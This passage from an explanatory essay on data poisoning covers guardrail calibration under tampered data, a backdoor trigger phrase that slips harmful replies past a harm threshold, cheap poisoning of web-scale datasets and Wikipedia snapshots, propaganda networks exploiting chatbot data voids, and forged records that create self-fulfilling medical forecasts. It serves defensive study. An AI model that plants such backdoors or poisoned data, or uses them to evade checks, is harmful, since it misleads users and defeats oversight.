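An attacker could tamper with the 299 cases instead. The attacker would do best to target the harmful replies with the lowest estimates, because removing them raises the threshold. If the attacker can remove or alter at most r cases, at least 15 − r of the original lowest 15 remain. The company can therefore use the (15 − r)th lowest estimate in the remaining file, which cannot be higher than the 15th lowest in the clean file.

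| Altered cases to allow for | Release only below | Harmful replies released if nobody tampered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15th lowest estimate | 5% |
| 5 | 10th lowest | 3.3% |
| 10 | 5th lowest | 1.7% |
| 14 | lowest | 0.3% |
| 15 | no safe threshold | 0%, because the guardrail withholds everything |

With a 5% limit on released harm, the method tolerates just under 5% altered cases, but with a 1% limit it would tolerate only two out of 299. In the earlier example, where staff recorded 200 of 300 injuries as harmless, no threshold based on their file could restore the guarantee, so the company would need cases from another source, such as hospital records.

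The guarantee is also an average over harmful replies, like the calibration guarantees discussed earlier. Suppose a backdoor lowers the harm estimate to zero whenever a reply contains a certain phrase, and one harmful reply in a thousand contains it by chance. The 299 verified cases will probably include no such replies, and the guardrail could release every harmful reply with the phrase without exceeding the 5% limit. An attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every request and try to get the chatbot to repeat it. If the chatbot does, its replies would no longer resemble the verified cases, and the 5% limit would not apply to them.

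## Manipulated data and self-fulfilling forecasts in deployed systems

In most of these experiments, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. Outside the laboratory, an attacker first has to get false records into data that developers use, and those records then have to change a model's outputs. An attacker can sometimes insert the records with few resources, but it is harder to establish how much they have affected the outputs.

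### Access to web-scale datasets

Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images from those addresses, so whoever controls an address at the time decides what the developer receives. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that some addresses were on domains whose registrations had lapsed. For about $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, roughly 40,000 images. The team bought a few of these domains, served no images from them and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

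Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way because developers usually train on copies that it publishes on a fixed schedule. A copy includes any vandalism on a page when the copy is made, even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that false edits could have got into the copies of 6.5% of English articles, with a median of 8.2% for the other languages they examined. Account bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

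The team didn't poison any public dataset, and they found no sign that anyone else had used lapsed domains for this purpose. They searched two datasets for domains whose owner and images had both changed. Only one matched, and its new owner was serving advertisements.

After the team's warning, the maintainers of six datasets began to publish cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that show whether a file has changed. The team also added a hash check to the most popular download tool. The check discards a lot of data, because websites often resize or re-encode their images. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back while trusted editors correct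 it. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

A hash only shows that a file hasn't changed, so it can't detect a page that was false from the start. Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many developers train on, has no trusted earlier version to check against. Lapsed domains are a problem for contextualization too. If someone buys a hospital's old web address, a source label based on the address will attribute the buyer's claims to the hospital.

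### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to feed false claims to AI systems is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, the network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, and a French government agency exposed it in February of that year. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the sites mostly copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Several groups of analysts have inferred that the network is meant for web crawlers and chatbots rather than human readers.

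NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time. Ridl, an online journal about Russia, adds that the chatbots debunked the claims in 48% of cases and declined to answer in 18%, and that 56 of the 450 responses linked directly to Pravda sites.

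A month later, a test by academic researchers produced a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2, four times each from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 responses, 21 supported the disinformation. Thirty-four responses linked to Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support a false claim. Gemini supported disinformation most often, in 13.5% of its responses.

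Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or scoring scheme, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers against the chatbots even though they had flagged the claim as disinformation. Six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested were also absent from the later test. These differences could easily explain much of the gap, but nobody can say how much without NewsGuard's data.

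Alyukov and colleagues also disagree about the cause. They attribute the links to data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources barely cover, rather than to successful manipulation. All 34 links came from prompts about narrow claims, including some that appeared only in Pravda stories, and none came from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. A chatbot that searches the web for one of these narrow claims finds little besides Pravda stories.

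I would put less weight on this distinction than Alyukov and colleagues do. An attacker who understands data voids will publish false claims where nobody else is writing, and they accept that people can create voids artificially. The results on targeted poisoning also suggest that answers to rare questions are the easiest to corrupt. Their explanation is reassuring for someone who asks a chatbot about the war in general, but much less so for someone who asks about a new sleeping pill that only its manufacturer has written about.

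Tests from 2026 fit the idea that coverage matters. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them, and false stories went unchallenged less often in their answers than on the first page of search results. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), from GDI, an organisation that tracks disinformation, tested claims chosen for having little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, though often with a warning.

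| Test | Questions | Systems | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false Pravda stories | Ten chatbots | 450 | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 prompts, ten of them on narrow claims | Four chatbots | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 false stories from three countries | Six chatbots | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
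| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims in known data voids | Claude Sonnet 5 | 128 | About 20% presented the claim as true |
| GDI, October 2026 | The same | Mistral Large | 128 | About 34% presented the claim as true |

The rows use different questions and scoring, so they can't show whether chatbots have improved since 2025. GDI's test also shows that a chatbot's answer to the same question can vary widely. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

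In one answer about Volnoye, Claude repeated the claim but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry, and that it couldn't find independent confirmation. This is close to what contextualization is supposed to achieve, but such warnings seem to be uncommon. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), 73.2% of the 149 responses that cited or used content from attacker-controlled sources gave no warning.

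Blocking known propaganda sites has shown limited benefit. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers whose search results included those sites fell from 30 out of 34 to one. About as many answers agreed with the false claim as before, although the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. *SWARM* (2026), a study of 2,183 search results in nine languages, found that a blocklist missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites also carried it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* describes how propaganda reached Wikipedia through contributors who cited Pravda sites. A predictor given only "Wikipedia" as the source would give such claims too much weight.

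### From web crawls to trained models

All of these tests may mainly reflect what chatbots find when they search the web, and the evidence that Pravda has corrupted any model's training is weak. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl held 37 pages from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Since a monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion items, that is at most about 0.002% of one crawl. This small share is not very reassuring, because laboratory evidence shows that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share. But developers filter these pages before training, and nobody knows how many survive.

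DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorized Russian propaganda by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it could complete the rest. The model reproduced an article from the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The test couldn't cover the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

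DFRLab's claim that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models seems too strong. Even a perfect completion of an RT article shows only that a model can predict what RT wrote, not that it would label the article's claims true. Some developers have acted without better evidence. The TildeOpen team, for example, removed Pravda's domains from its training data.

There is much better evidence for Chinese state media. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, a paper in *Nature*, followed the influence through several stages:

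- **Presence.** They compared CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese portion, shared long passages with those articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%.
- **Memorisation.** Given the first ten words of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, commercial models completed it 3% to 10% of the time.
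- **Effect of training.** They trained Llama 2 13B further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text had a similar effect, but a weaker one.
- **Commercial models.** Human raters who didn't know which answer was which judged the answer to a Chinese prompt more favourable to China than the answer to the same prompt in English in 75.3% of comparisons, according to the project's website.

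They also found that, across 37 countries with a dominant national language, models prompted in a country's language gave more favourable answers about its government where media freedom was lower. This is a correlation, and people who write in different languages may have different opinions. Waight and colleagues say that no single study settles the matter, but that state influence on training data best explains all the studies together. The training experiment is the most convincing evidence because it changed the data and measured the effect.

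They think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, so it isn't data poisoning in the usual sense. But it resembles the attacks on Bayesian posteriors, because states duplicate records when they order newspapers to print the same article and delete records when they censor criticism. It would be hard to catch this with source labels, since only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other sites, where they could look like independent agreement.

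### Poisoning that nobody would notice

Researchers noticed the Pravda network because it published millions of articles on sites they could link to one another. Someone who wanted to corrupt one answer about one drug could publish far less, on a site nobody was watching. If they planted a backdoor, ordinary users would never see it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets carefully, but their search could have detected only one kind of tampering.

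False answers aren't good evidence of poisoning either, since a model can make an ordinary mistake or find only one source. Outsiders would need the training data and the retrieved documents to tell these causes apart, and most companies don't publish their training data. Like the laboratory models, these chatbots are imperfect stand-ins for Scientist AI. They can also search for a rebuttal when someone asks about a false story, while a predictor without search would have only its training data and the documents someone gave it.

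### Accurate forecasts that harm patients

Deployed predictions can also cause harm when the records are accurate and there is no attacker, if people act on a forecast in a way that helps it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives an example involving radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict who will survive six months. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the patients who benefit most.

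Suppose the hospital has 100 patients of each kind and used to treat them all. The usual measure of how well a model separates survivors from others is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Slow-growing tumours | Fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: the hospital treats everyone | 60 survive | 40 survive | 0.60 |
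| After: it treats only slow-growing tumours | 60 survive | 20 survive | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die, but the model appears to perform better than before because the gap in survival between the two groups has doubled, which makes the survivors easier to pick out.

A calibration check would at first reveal a problem, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. Retraining the model on recent records, the obvious response, would remove this warning without helping anyone. The new model forecasts 20%, the hospital withholds treatment as before, and 20% survive. This forecast is self-consistent, so it would pass every later check of its accuracy.

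Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version for simple cases, where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If a model was calibrated on the old records, it stays calibrated after deployment only if its use changes no treatment, or changes treatment only for patients whom the treatment doesn't affect. In either case, the model hasn't improved patients' outcomes. But if doctors give preventive drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen. The model's AUC may then fall, and a hospital that tracks only accuracy might withdraw a model that is saving lives.

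The paper uses proofs and simulations, not patient data, so it can't show how often this happens. But the practice behind its example is real, as doctors have prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer that are designed to prevent overtreatment of patients with a poor outlook.

An attacker could exploit the same loop. Suppose a treatment raises survival in some group from 40% to 60%, and every patient in the group currently gets it. The attacker forges records that lead a model to forecast 40% survival for the group. Doctors treat only patients whose forecast is above 50%, so they withhold the treatment, 40% of the group survive, and the false forecast becomes true. As in the startup example, deleting the forged records later wouldn't undo this.

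Two forecasts, one with treatment and one without, would be a better guide for doctors. The Scientist AI design allows this because its predictor can estimate the effects of an intervention. But once doctors stop treating the group, new records no longer show what treatment would do, and the predictor has to rely on older records that an attacker may have corrupted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then compares how their patients fare. This measures the harm directly, however accurate the model is.
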